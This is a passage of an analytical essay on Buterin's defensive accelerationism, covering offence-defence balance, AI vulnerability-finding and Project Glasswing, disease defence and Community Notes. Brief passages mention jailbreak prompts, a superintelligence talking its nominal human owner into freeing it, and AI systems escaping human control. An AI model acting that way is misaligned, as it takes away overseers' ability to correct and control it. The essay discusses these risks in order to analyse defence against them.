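Buterin traces d/acc back to Bostrom's principle and adds a mostly political argument, that easy defence makes people freer as well as safer. His main example is Switzerland, where the provinces hold much of the power, referendums settle major questions, and many people don't know who the president is. He credits this partly to good political strategy and partly to the mountains, which make the country hard to invade. He sees the opposite of good government on the Eurasian steppe, an open grassland that was easy to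 invade. Where attack is easy, people need a protector strong enough to keep out an invading army, and such a protector is also strong enough to oppress them.

The geography supports Buterin's argument less than he would like. Afghanistan's mountains have frustrated several empires, but the country is not considered a model of liberal government. Mountains keep outsiders away but don't determine how the people inside treat each other. Buterin seems to recognize this in his 2025 essay, where he says he wants defence like Switzerland's rather than like the castles of medieval lords, which protected the lords who owned them. Easy defence probably helps a free society survive more than it helps create one.

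Buterin's other argument comes from an experiment with Gitcoin Grants, an online scheme that funds public projects around Ethereum according to how many people contribute to each. People could reward projects they liked but had no way to object to ones they thought harmful, so he proposed letting them pay to reduce a project's funding. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to agree on punishing harm than on rewarding good, and that attempts to punish harm often end in mob justice or in handing the decision to a small board.

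Defensive technology reduces the number of these decisions. If scientists can make a vaccine quickly, governments have less reason to punish people for spreading a disease. If computers are secure, the police have fewer hackers to pursue across borders. This argument seems better than the one about mountains because it explains why someone who distrusts both governments and mobs would care so much about air filters.

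### The four areas of defence

Buterin divides defence of the physical world by size, and defence of the digital world by how easily people can agree who the attacker is.

Large-scale physical defence includes shelters and anti-missile systems, but he thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains rather than the blasts or initial radiation, so local food and power production could save more people than interceptors. Local production would also be hard to use to attack anyone.

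Biological defence means making it hard for diseases to spread. In his 2025 essay, Buterin imagines a new virus in 2042. The day after scientists sequence it, pocket air testers get a software update to detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility follow within weeks. Most people do nothing special, because buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak. Twenty years earlier, the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

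In cyber defence, people can agree who the attacker is, because emptying someone's account is clearly theft and not the expression of an opinion. Buterin's favourite tools here include zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to let someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. For example, a voter could prove that she is a citizen who hasn't voted yet without revealing her name.

Information defence covers cases where people disagree about who is attacking, such as arguments over misinformation. Buterin doesn't trust a central authority to settle these disputes. He prefers systems like Community Notes on X, which adds a correction to a post only if users from across the political spectrum rate the correction helpful.

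In 2025 he added another axis, from "survive" to "thrive", because critics could fairly ask what the safety was for. He argues that the same research often serves both.

| Area | Helping people survive | Helping people thrive |
|---|---|---|
| Large physical | Solar panels and batteries keep the power on when supply chains fail. | They also provide cheap, clean energy for economic growth. |
| Biological | Research on viruses that linger in the body may lead to treatments for Long Covid. | The same research may help with Alzheimer's disease and ageing. |
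| Cyber | Zero-knowledge proofs protect people's privacy. | Scientists can use data that people would otherwise refuse to share. |
| Information | Community Notes helps people check claims in a hostile environment. | Pol.is, which uses a similar method, helps communities find points of agreement. |

The new axis makes d/acc more attractive to anyone who wants to build a business, since people pay more readily for things that improve their lives than for protection they may never need. But it also makes the idea vaguer. Almost any useful invention helps people thrive, so d/acc has to rely mainly on the word "defensive" to exclude technologies.

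### What goes wrong without each part

Buterin also explains d/acc by considering what happens when each part is removed. Decentralized acceleration without defence leaves people in need of a strong protector, as on the steppe. It also offers no good protection if AIs gain power at the expense of humans in general, since spreading AI widely doesn't by itself keep humans in charge of it.

Defence without decentralization leads to plans for total control. Bostrom described one scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and sound for computers to inspect. Buterin objects that the people in charge are often the source of the danger. His example is Covid, which may have come from risky virus research that several governments funded. The World Health Organization then took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. Covid's origin is still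 disputed, but the delay alone is bad enough to support his point, because people all over the world were relying on the same organization's advice.

If people keep defence and decentralization but try to stop progress, they give up the benefits of technology and reward whoever cheats. Buterin admits that holding back sometimes works, as with the limited spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think it can work forever, at least without a totalitarian government to enforce it.

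The parts of d/acc can conflict, which Buterin tends to understate. Filtering the air in every building would be defensive, but many landlords won't pay for it unless a government makes them. Decentralized defence will therefore sometimes need a central authority to get it started. This doesn't refute d/acc, because Buterin is willing to accept some government intervention if changing the culture isn't enough.

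### Can anyone tell in advance which technologies defend?

People have been very bad at predicting the effects of weapons. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Soviet censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it, and American engineers used it to help design a stealth bomber. Sandberg says that if Cold War censors could miss this, other people should be modest about their predictions.

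Defences can also have bad effects while working exactly as intended. A country with a good shield against nuclear missiles has less to fear from retaliation, so it may be more willing to strike first, and its rivals may attack before the shield is ready. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack serves a defensive purpose, which is to deter anyone from attacking, even though it consists of weapons that can destroy cities. Nielsen lists both cases, along with brain implants, vaccines and attempts to cool the climate artificially. He has often met people who consider one of these cases obviously defensive and others who consider the same case obviously offensive.

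In his original paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting" for safety, because it could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology and other threats. He also listed surveillance, which Buterin regards as one of the main ways a dictatorship might become permanent. Nielsen suspects that what people consider defensive depends on what they currently fear. Technologists in 2002 worried about nanotechnology, so superintelligence looked like a defence, but many now worry about superintelligence itself and few would list it.

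Even a defence that works perfectly can do harm if it protects something bad. The forum essay *Beyond Defensive Technology* argues that most defensive technologies protect the status quo by preventing changes, detecting them early, or restoring things to normal afterwards. This is good when the change is a fire or a pandemic. But some defences would also help a dictator. For example, AI safety researchers work on making models resist "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, so that criminals can't misuse them. A dictator would want this too, so that his subjects couldn't trick the AI that monitors them.

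Buterin responds to the general problem by arguing that every useful principle has unclear edges. People disagree about whether taxes reduce or increase freedom, but they don't abandon the idea of freedom. Some of his examples are clear enough, such as air filters, which very few people would use as weapons.

This is a fair defence of the principle, but it doesn't help someone deciding which projects to fund. Nielsen worries that people are already spending money on the basis of this label, and that a misjudged project could create more danger than it removes. He recommends asking several independent groups to judge each project, and asking again as circumstances change. Sandberg adds, as a rule of thumb, that predictions are more reliable when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, as with the energy of a nuclear bomb, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads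 slowly. They are least reliable for general-purpose technologies, which have thousands of uses, and AI is among the most general-purpose.

One way to assess a technology is to ask what would happen if everyone had it, including one's enemies. The world would clearly be safer if everyone had vaccines and air filters. If everyone had missile shields, nuclear deterrence might fail. AI models that nobody could jailbreak would help protect democracies from criminals, but they would also help protect dictators from their subjects. This test doesn't settle every case, but it shows that a technology's effect on safety often depends on who gets it first and what else they have.

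### A worked case: programs that find software flaws

AI that searches software for security flaws is a good test of whether technology can be steered toward defense, because the same program that helps defenders find and fix flaws can help attackers break in.

Suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws, and its maker and an attacker search for them independently with equally good tools. If each tool finds any given flaw with probability p, the attacker will find, on average, 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the maker missed.

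| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Improving the tools from 10% to 50% gives the attacker almost three times as many ways in, but improving them from 50% to 99% removes nearly all of these. The technology therefore favours attack while it is mediocre and defence once it is excellent, so classifying it correctly as offensive or defensive requires knowing how good it will get.

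Two copies of the same tool would probably find many of the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. A company can search its software before releasing it, while an attacker usually has to wait until its release. Bostrom's point about order applies here on a small scale. If the company gets the tool even a few months before everyone else and uses the time well, an attacker with the same tool may find few flaws still worth exploiting.

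However, the table assumes that the maker instantly fixes every flaw it finds. In practice, someone has to write the fix and check that it doesn't break anything, and then customers have to install it. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. A phone company that updates its customers' phones overnight may still benefit overall, but a hospital with fifteen-year-old equipment may never install the fix. For the hospital, a tool that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them increases the risk of attack.

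Whether the program favours defence therefore depends on more than the program itself. A funder who wanted it to do so would give it to software makers first, pay people to write the repairs, and help places like hospitals replace equipment that nobody can update. The last two measures have little to do with AI, so a funder looking only for defensive inventions might overlook them.

### A fire code or safer matches

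*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) suggests that the problem is deeper than a difficulty with labels. It argues that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", so people can't gain the understanding they need for the benefits without also making harmful uses possible. Quantum mechanics led to computer chips and much of modern chemistry, but also to nuclear weapons. Biologists who want to use viruses to deliver gene therapy have to learn how viruses avoid the immune system, and someone could use the same knowledge to make a disease worse.

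People may also discover dangers by accident. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly thought that one form of lithium in the bomb would do nothing. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. Nielsen worries that a superintelligence would make discoveries like this far more often.

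Nielsen therefore has little faith in making each AI system safe individually. His example is Evo 2, an open-weight AI model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex life out of the training data, and the model was very bad at designing viruses that infect people. But he thinks others could easily undo this by training the model further, and that many would have legitimate medical reasons to do so.

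Nielsen compares the situation to fire. People reduced the danger with fire-resistant materials, alarms, sprinklers, inspections and fire brigades, not by inventing a match that won't burn down houses. By 2014 Americans were spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen wants a similar approach to dangerous technology, which he calls "external alignment" and which involves making the world outside the AI system safe. In Sandberg's terms, he thinks AI companies put too much effort into safety technologies and the world puts too little into defensive ones.

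The analogy is better than it first appears, because people did invent safer matches. A safety match lights only when struck on the strip on its box, which prevents a lot of accidents but doesn't stop an arsonist. Alignment might work the same way. It could prevent an AI system from causing a disaster nobody wanted, which would be very valuable, but it wouldn't stop someone from training a different system without the safeguards.

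Unlike a match, a superintelligence could have goals of its own and look for gaps in the safety rules meant to contain it. Making the system itself safe therefore matters much more for AI than for matches, and Nielsen's claim that a powerful and stably aligned AI is an "oxymoron" seems too strong. He accepts the real danger of AI systems escaping human control, but treats it as one case of a more general problem with technologies that put great destructive power in few hands.

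Fire codes developed slowly, as cities learned from centuries of fires that people survived. The blog post *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes a thought experiment in which Nielsen imagines all of the twentieth century's technological problems, including hydrogen bombs, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change, arriving in 1901, followed by equally difficult sets in 1902 and 1903. Nielsen thinks such a world would eventually collapse, because institutions can't learn a hundred times faster just because technology advances that quickly. nescio13 is somewhat more hopeful, noting that countries that were political enemies did manage several of these problems at once, but doubts that there is enough time or good enough leadership to do it again.

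Nielsen partly relies on markets to supply safety. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft, because passengers won't fly on planes that fall apart. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to trace, or falls on someone other than the customer. nescio13 objects that even the successes owe a lot to government. Officials certify aircraft and investigate crashes, and the law makes companies pay for accidents they could have prevented. This objection seems right, and it counts against the view that builders alone can produce the world d/acc wants.

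Fire safety also depends on surveillance, if only by smoke detectors and inspectors. This makes Buterin uncomfortable because surveillance gives whoever does it power over everyone else. Nielsen shares the concern and thinks cryptography could help. For example, a company that makes DNA to order could check each order against a list of dangerous sequences without being able to read its customers' designs. Nielsen admits nobody yet knows how to do this for dangerous technology in general.

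Nielsen's most serious objection to d/acc appears in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), written two days after Buterin's essay. He considers the possibility of "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilization and that anyone could make cheaply once they knew how. No safety measures would be good enough, and the only protection would be for nobody to find out how to make them. D/acc has no way to keep people ignorant, and by speeding up science it might lead them to a recipe sooner. Nobody knows whether such recipes exist. Nielsen thinks d/acc is very sensible if they don't, and a good start that leaves the main problem unsolved if they do.

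Nielsen seems to be acting on this view. A few days before nescio13 wrote, he took his well-known textbook on neural networks offline because he no longer wanted to help train people to work on advanced AI.

### AI as a tool, and merging with it

Buterin agrees that the technologies described so far don't solve the problem of superintelligence, and he has a separate proposal for that. He first rejects two popular ones. One is a single, well-run global project to build superintelligence, which he thinks hardly anyone would trust. The other is many competing AIs that keep each other in check. He has seen from Ethereum how much work that sort of balance takes. Its supporters needed a deliberate campaign to cut the share of the network run by one program from over 70% to under 45%. With superintelligent AIs, the strongest might improve itself and pull so far ahead that nobody could restore the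 balance.

Even if the balance held, Buterin doesn't like where it would lead. When he asked people for a story about superintelligence that they would want to live in, the most common answer by far was Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where humans live in comfort while AIs make all the important decisions. Buterin thinks those humans are basically pets. He also doubts that humans could stay in charge by giving orders. He compares the AI to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could probably talk the child into signing a paper that set the adult free.

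Nielsen thinks this argument needs more work, since chess computers are far better than any human and show no sign of taking over the world championship. But the championship is restricted to humans, while businesses and armies have no such rule. A company that can get better decisions from an AI has a strong reason to use it.

So Buterin wants humans to become part of the superintelligence. His 2025 essay sets out three stages:

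1. Today, companies build AI as a tool and avoid highly autonomous agents, meaning systems that pursue a task over many steps without waiting for instructions. A drawing program where the artist and the AI take turns improving a picture is a tool in this sense.
2. Next, people connect themselves more closely to AI through virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and brain-computer interfaces. These interfaces could cut the time it takes to exchange information with a machine from seconds to milliseconds.
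3. Eventually, superintelligence is a close combination of humans and machines. This might involve improving the brain biologically, or "uploading", which means copying a mind onto a computer.

He argues that human feedback at every step would make AI less likely to do something nobody wants. He also thinks this approach gives engineers something to build, whereas much of the AI safety movement mainly tells them to stop.

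The industry has not followed the first stage of this plan. In 2026, AI agents do much of the work at the leading AI companies, often with a human reviewing the result afterwards. Some of this might still count as using a tool. Buterin contrasts "mecha suits for the human mind", which regularly respond to what the user wants, with new forms of "self-sustaining intelligent life". An agent that works on a program for a few hours before reporting back is somewhere between the two, but it works more like an employee than a tool.

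Companies have moved in this direction because waiting for humans slows the work, and the relative delay grows as AI gets faster. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and an AI takes one minute over each while a person needs five minutes to check it. The job takes two hours with the checks and 20 minutes without them, so removing the human makes it six times faster. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 102 minutes with the checks and two minutes without them, so removing the human makes it 51 times faster.

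A brain-computer interface wouldn't help much with this by itself. It might save the few seconds a person spends reading and typing, but they spend most of the five minutes understanding what the AI did.

Buterin already answered the objection about speed in his 2023 essay. He wrote that no group of humans using tools with their hands could hold their own against an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. He saw tools as only the beginning, and he expects people to need faster and better minds, perhaps ones that run on computers. Many people would find this solution nearly as alarming as the problem.

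Nielsen also worries that brain implants could give the companies that make them, or a government that controls those companies, enormous influence over how people think. Buterin wants open-source developers to lead their development for this reason. But Nielsen points out that very few people can modify the open-source software they use, so power would still end up with the people who make the tools. In *Which Future?* he says that enhancing humans may also speed up the race for dangerous technology, and he isn't sure whether it would make the underlying problem better or worse.

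The biggest difficulty is that differential technological development would require human enhancements to come before superintelligence, and at present they are clearly behind. People can already control a computer with a brain implant, but nobody is close to uploading a mind, and superintelligence may be only a few years away. Buterin hopes that making users legally liable for harm would push companies back towards building tools. Merging with AI might still be possible if liability or a soft pause delayed superintelligence for long enough. Otherwise, superintelligence will probably arrive long before humans are ready to be part of it.

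## Can defence keep up with attack?

D/acc is a good plan only if people can defend themselves about as fast as others find new ways to attack. If attack gets cheaper faster than defence, people will fall behind even if they buy air filters and secure software, and they will turn to the strong protector that Buterin wants them to do without. Researchers use the term "offence-defence balance" for how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack.

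Death rates in war don't seem to measure the balance between attack and defence. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* makes this objection in reply to Maxwell Tabarrok, who has argued that the balance rarely changes. His evidence is that the share of people who die in wars shows no clear long-run trend, even though weapons have improved enormously over the centuries. But two countries with hydrogen bombs might keep the peace for eighty years because neither can defend its cities, so their low death rate wouldn't show that either could stop an attack.

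### More spending can help attackers first and defenders later

If a country builds a wall along half its border, invaders will walk around it. The second half of the wall costs as much as the first but adds far more protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) build a theory on this observation in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* Their example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that stopped short of the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

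Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory describes what happens when attacker and defender increase their spending together. At low levels of spending, extra money mostly helps the attacker, who can concentrate on places where defences are thin. In their model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and has to spread troops evenly, while the attacker masses troops at a few points. But only so many troops can usefully fit in one place. Once the defender can afford to fill the whole front to that limit, the attacker can't outnumber the defender anywhere, and further spending by both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

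It happens only when a defender who fully covers a point can win there, the defender has the resources to cover every point, and an attack that fails at every point also fails overall. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions but missile defence probably doesn't.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think software does. The "points" are undiscovered flaws, and each side finds some of them at random. If the attacker finds A of N flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to hold A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defender missed. With 100 flaws and equal effort, the formula gives the same numbers as the earlier table of flaws that only the attacker knows. The defender does even better if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. They wrote this in 2019, when human testers could still find flaws that automated tools missed, and they declined to predict who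 would benefit in the short run.

### A toy example with repairs

Both the formula and the earlier table treat a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. The toy example below, which uses invented numbers, also accounts for the work of fixing it.

The program again has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p. The defender now has probability f of fixing a flaw it has found. A flaw is closed only if the defender both finds and fixes it, which has probability pf. So the attacker knows of 100p(1 − pf) open flaws.

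| Chance that each side finds a flaw (p) | Every found flaw fixed (f = 1) | 90% fixed (f = 0.9) | Half fixed (f = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 17 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, excellent tools nearly eliminate the danger. If it fixes only half, the attacker's usable flaws rise from about 10 to 50 as the tools go from finding 10% of flaws to finding all of them, and defence never gains its long-run advantage. The number of usable flaws peaks at p = 1/(2f), where p is the share of flaws the tools find and f is the share of those that the defender fixes. When f is a half or less, every improvement in the tools therefore helps the attacker. The defender is better off with perfect tools than with tools that find 10% of flaws only if f is above about 91%.

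The example implies that finding flaws is easier than repairing them, and that a society may make itself less safe if it buys better search tools for everyone without also paying for repairs. This doesn't mean defenders should avoid AI. If the defender stopped searching while the attacker's tools found 99% of the flaws, the attacker would have 99 of them instead of 50.

The search tools have improved. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in an academic benchmark called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. If p rose from 20% to 85%, the attacker's total would fall from 16 to 13 if defenders repaired every flaw they found, but rise from 18 to 49 if they repaired only half. For real software, p is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

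### A record year for software flaws

By 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities published since January. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) also cites a separate count of 97,664, from a site that recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI. These totals count the flaws that people found and published, many of which had existed for years, so they don't show that software got worse. They also count a trivial bug the same as one that lets an attacker take over a hospital's computers.

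VulnCheck also finds that attackers exploit a steady share of published flaws, about 1.4%, so a doubled total means twice as many exploited flaws, or roughly 1,400 instead of 700. Google's threat researchers count differently and get much smaller numbers, but theirs are rising too. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that they found 141 flaws that were both published and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate is up by about two thirds. Neither count includes attacks that nobody noticed, and neither measures damage, though one exploited flaw might have ten victims and another ten million.

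VulnCheck reported in July that about 1% of AI-discovered flaws had been exploited, according to Poireault (2026) in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. One of the firm's researchers concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping them break in. Google, however, thinks AI may be helping attackers by comparing software before and after a repair. It attributes the increase in exploitation to attackers quickly turning known flaws into attacks, rather than to a surge in secret ones. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that a freely downloadable model could turn published fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

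Microsoft provides the best evidence that repairs can keep up with discoveries. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and credits language models for finding so many. Attackers were already exploiting only one of them. Microsoft fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total above 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier it was fixing about 100 a month. A company that can increase its repairs more than tenfold in a year could plausibly reach the right-hand end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where better tools favour the defender.

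However, Microsoft's figures count the fixes it shipped, not the ones its customers installed. Security teams at other companies have to test and install these large batches, and experts say the work is straining them. The number of fixes also doesn't show how many flaws remain. The 1,400 flaws Microsoft found in a month would be most of the total if its software contained 2,000, but less than 1% if it contained 200,000.

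### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a large test of differential technological development. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 to let defenders search important software with a powerful model before attackers had one as good. Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that about 50 initial partners got early access to Claude Mythos Preview and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can inspect and volunteers often maintain, and reported flaws to the maintainers.

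Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, many of them without an outside check, and knew of 629 that maintainers had fixed.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results of Anthropic's Glasswing "a staggering failure". VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, in the same review, another 4,866 flaws had been sent to maintainers but not marked as fixed.

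Garrity's figure of 217 comes from the ledger of individual flaws on Anthropic's site, while 629 is the total of known repairs on the site's dashboard. The ledger is probably out of date. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger had 202 fixes and the dashboard 421. His own search also turned up 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed.

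Even by the higher figure, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. This share differs from f in the toy example because many of the reports were recent and maintainers may still act on them. In May the dashboard listed 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or 6%, as quoted at the time in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). So the share of flaws fixed doubled in under six months, while the number reported but not fixed tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

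KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public numbers also leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software. These repairs may be the project's biggest benefit. Garrity's figures are therefore good evidence about volunteers who maintain open-source software but poor evidence about large companies.

Both Anthropic and its critics think people are the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 possible flaws it had found. It then began offering maintainers a free scanner that sends them findings directly. This moves some of the checking to these volunteers, who have less time to fix flaws when they have to dismiss false alarms. Garrity looked at 34 of Anthropic's reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and found that its maintainers had rejected 19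 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as minor and not yet assessed nine.

Meanwhile, other people are finding the same flaws. The ledger had two duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. Garrity had warned that this would happen if flaws sat unfixed for long. If people who report flaws can rediscover them, attackers probably can too. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap helps the defender, but only if the flaws are then fixed.

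Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90. A shorter deadline pushes maintainers to fix a flaw before attackers find it, but if they miss the deadline, everyone learns about the flaw while it is still open. Anthropic accepts that some software, including critical infrastructure, can't be repaired that quickly, and says it will agree a different schedule in those cases.

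### How long a head start lasts

A project like Glasswing can keep defenders ahead only until attackers get an equally good model, and open-weight models limit how long that takes. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) compared models on an index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute used slightly older models and estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

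These figures are closer to a maximum head start than a guaranteed one. A government may have a strong model of its own, and criminals may trick or steal a closed one before any open-weight model catches up. On the other hand, a test score isn't a successful attack, and criminals need time to learn to use a new tool. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks GLM-5.3 has reached roughly the level of Mythos, and that the disasters some people predicted had not clearly followed, though he was nervous about it after a wave of serious flaws and hacks in October. (Whether anyone should release such models is a separate dispute.)

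Six months is a long time for a company like Microsoft but very little for a volunteer with 50 unread reports. The large companies would help others most by spending part of their head start fixing the open-source software that everyone relies on.

### Disease defence has to cover nearly everyone

A contagious disease spreads from the first place it reaches, so an attacker might need to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect people almost everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later research, but their point about gaps applies especially strongly here.

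Suppose each infected person infects three others, and a city installs equipment that prevents 80% of infections wherever it runs. If the equipment covers places where half of all infections happen, each case still causes 3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 1.8 more, and the epidemic keeps growing. If it covers places where 90% of infections happen, each case causes only 0.84 more, and the epidemic dies out. The outbreak shrinks once coverage passes about 83%, so the city doesn't need to cover everywhere.

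Incomplete protection is still useful because it gives people more time to respond. If infections double every week, they multiply by about 20,000 in 100 days. If cleaner air and early testing stretch the doubling time to two weeks, infections multiply by about 140 in the same period. This is the best argument for building several imperfect defences at once, as Buterin wants.

Cleaning the air works very well in laboratories. Far-ultraviolet light, which has a short wavelength, inactivates airborne microbes but barely penetrates skin, so lamps can run while people are in the room. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported in *Scientific Reports* that five lamps in a room-sized chamber reduced live airborne bacteria by 98.4%. The chamber's ventilation replaced the air three times an hour, and the lamps had the same effect as replacing it another 184 times an hour.

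Results in occupied buildings are much less impressive. A randomized trial by Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, tested germicidal ultraviolet lamps in four Australian homes for older people. It found no statistically significant drop in infections on its main measure, though a secondary analysis found about 12% fewer respiratory infections a week. A smaller Australian trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, gave residents either a real bedroom air filter or a dummy one. People had fewer infections with the real filters, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

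These trials don't show that clean air is useless, because they tested only partial coverage. Residents still met carers at close range and breathed shared air in places without the equipment. Filters could also be worth buying even if their effect were modest. But we can't assume that a lamp that removes 98% of germs in a chamber will prevent anything like 98% of infections in a city, and Buterin's imagined outbreak of 2042, in which filters and some masks are enough, needs better evidence than these trials provide.

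Wastewater monitoring can reveal an outbreak before doctors notice it, because infected people shed genetic material from the virus into the sewers. In January 2025, researchers in Houston collected samples that contained measles virus ten days before the authorities confirmed the first two cases, and later published the result in the *American Journal of Public Health*. Ten days is valuable against a disease that spreads this fast. But measles is a familiar virus with a decades-old vaccine. A new virus would be harder to recognize, and detecting it early would help only if someone acted on the warning.

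Vaccines have a much stronger record, but they arrive late. In 2020 the first fully tested Covid vaccine won approval 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and by then the virus had spread around the world. Designing the vaccine took very little of that time. Most of the rest went on testing and manufacturing, which better design software wouldn't have shortened much.

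Uganda showed in 2025 how much preparation can speed up the response to an outbreak. It declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the more common Ebola virus, on 30 January, and a trial of a candidate vaccine began four days later, a record according to the World Health Organization. Researchers already knew the virus, so they had made doses and planned the trial in advance. The outbreak ended in April after 14 confirmed or probable cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked. Tracing and isolating patients' contacts may have been enough to end it.

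Countries can also lose this sort of preparation. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to redesign for a new virus.

### How Community Notes picks a correction

In Community Notes, the system on X that Buterin admires, volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. A simple majority vote would let the larger political side publish whatever it liked, so X uses a statistical model to look for agreement between the sides.

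In its basic form, the model predicts each rating as

μ + (rater's generosity) + (note's helpfulness) + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

where μ is the average rating. Nobody tells the system what anyone's politics are. It estimates the viewpoints from past ratings, by finding the numbers that best predict who rates what as helpful. It also prefers to explain a note's support by shared viewpoint where it can, so a note gets a high helpfulness score only if its support is broader than that. A note normally appears on the post once this score reaches 0.4.

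Suppose 900 raters are on one side of politics and 100 are on the other. Note A is approved by 95% of the larger group and 5% of the smaller one, while Note B is approved by 70% of each. A has 86% support overall and would easily beat B in a vote. But the model attributes most of A's support to political agreement, so it rates A about as helpful as a note that half of each group liked. B scores higher because viewpoint explains none of its support.

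Community Notes fits d/acc well. X publishes the code and data, so outsiders can check the results, and nobody at the company has to decide what is true. A group that wants to push through a false note has to win over people who normally disagree with it, or spend a long time posing as them.

The drawback is that most notes never appear. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined about 1.7 million notes in 2025 and found that more than 90% never reached the public. Some were bad and shouldn't have been published. Others were probably accurate but covered subjects so divisive that one side wouldn't approve any correction, and corrections often matter most on those subjects.

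In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), Isaac Slaughter and colleagues followed some 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes, and compared posts on which a note appeared with combinations of similar posts on which none did. After a note appeared, people reposted the post about 46% less than they would have without it. But over the post's whole life, the note reduced reposts by less than 12%.

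The difference between 46% and 12% is mostly due to delay. The figures imply that about three quarters of the reposts would have happened before the note appeared. If notes appeared soon enough to affect half of the reposts, the same effect would reduce the total by 23%, about twice as much. In 2024, Yuwei Chuai and colleagues looked for an effect across X as a whole and found no clear evidence that introducing the system had reduced engagement with misleading posts, which they also blamed on notes appearing too slowly.

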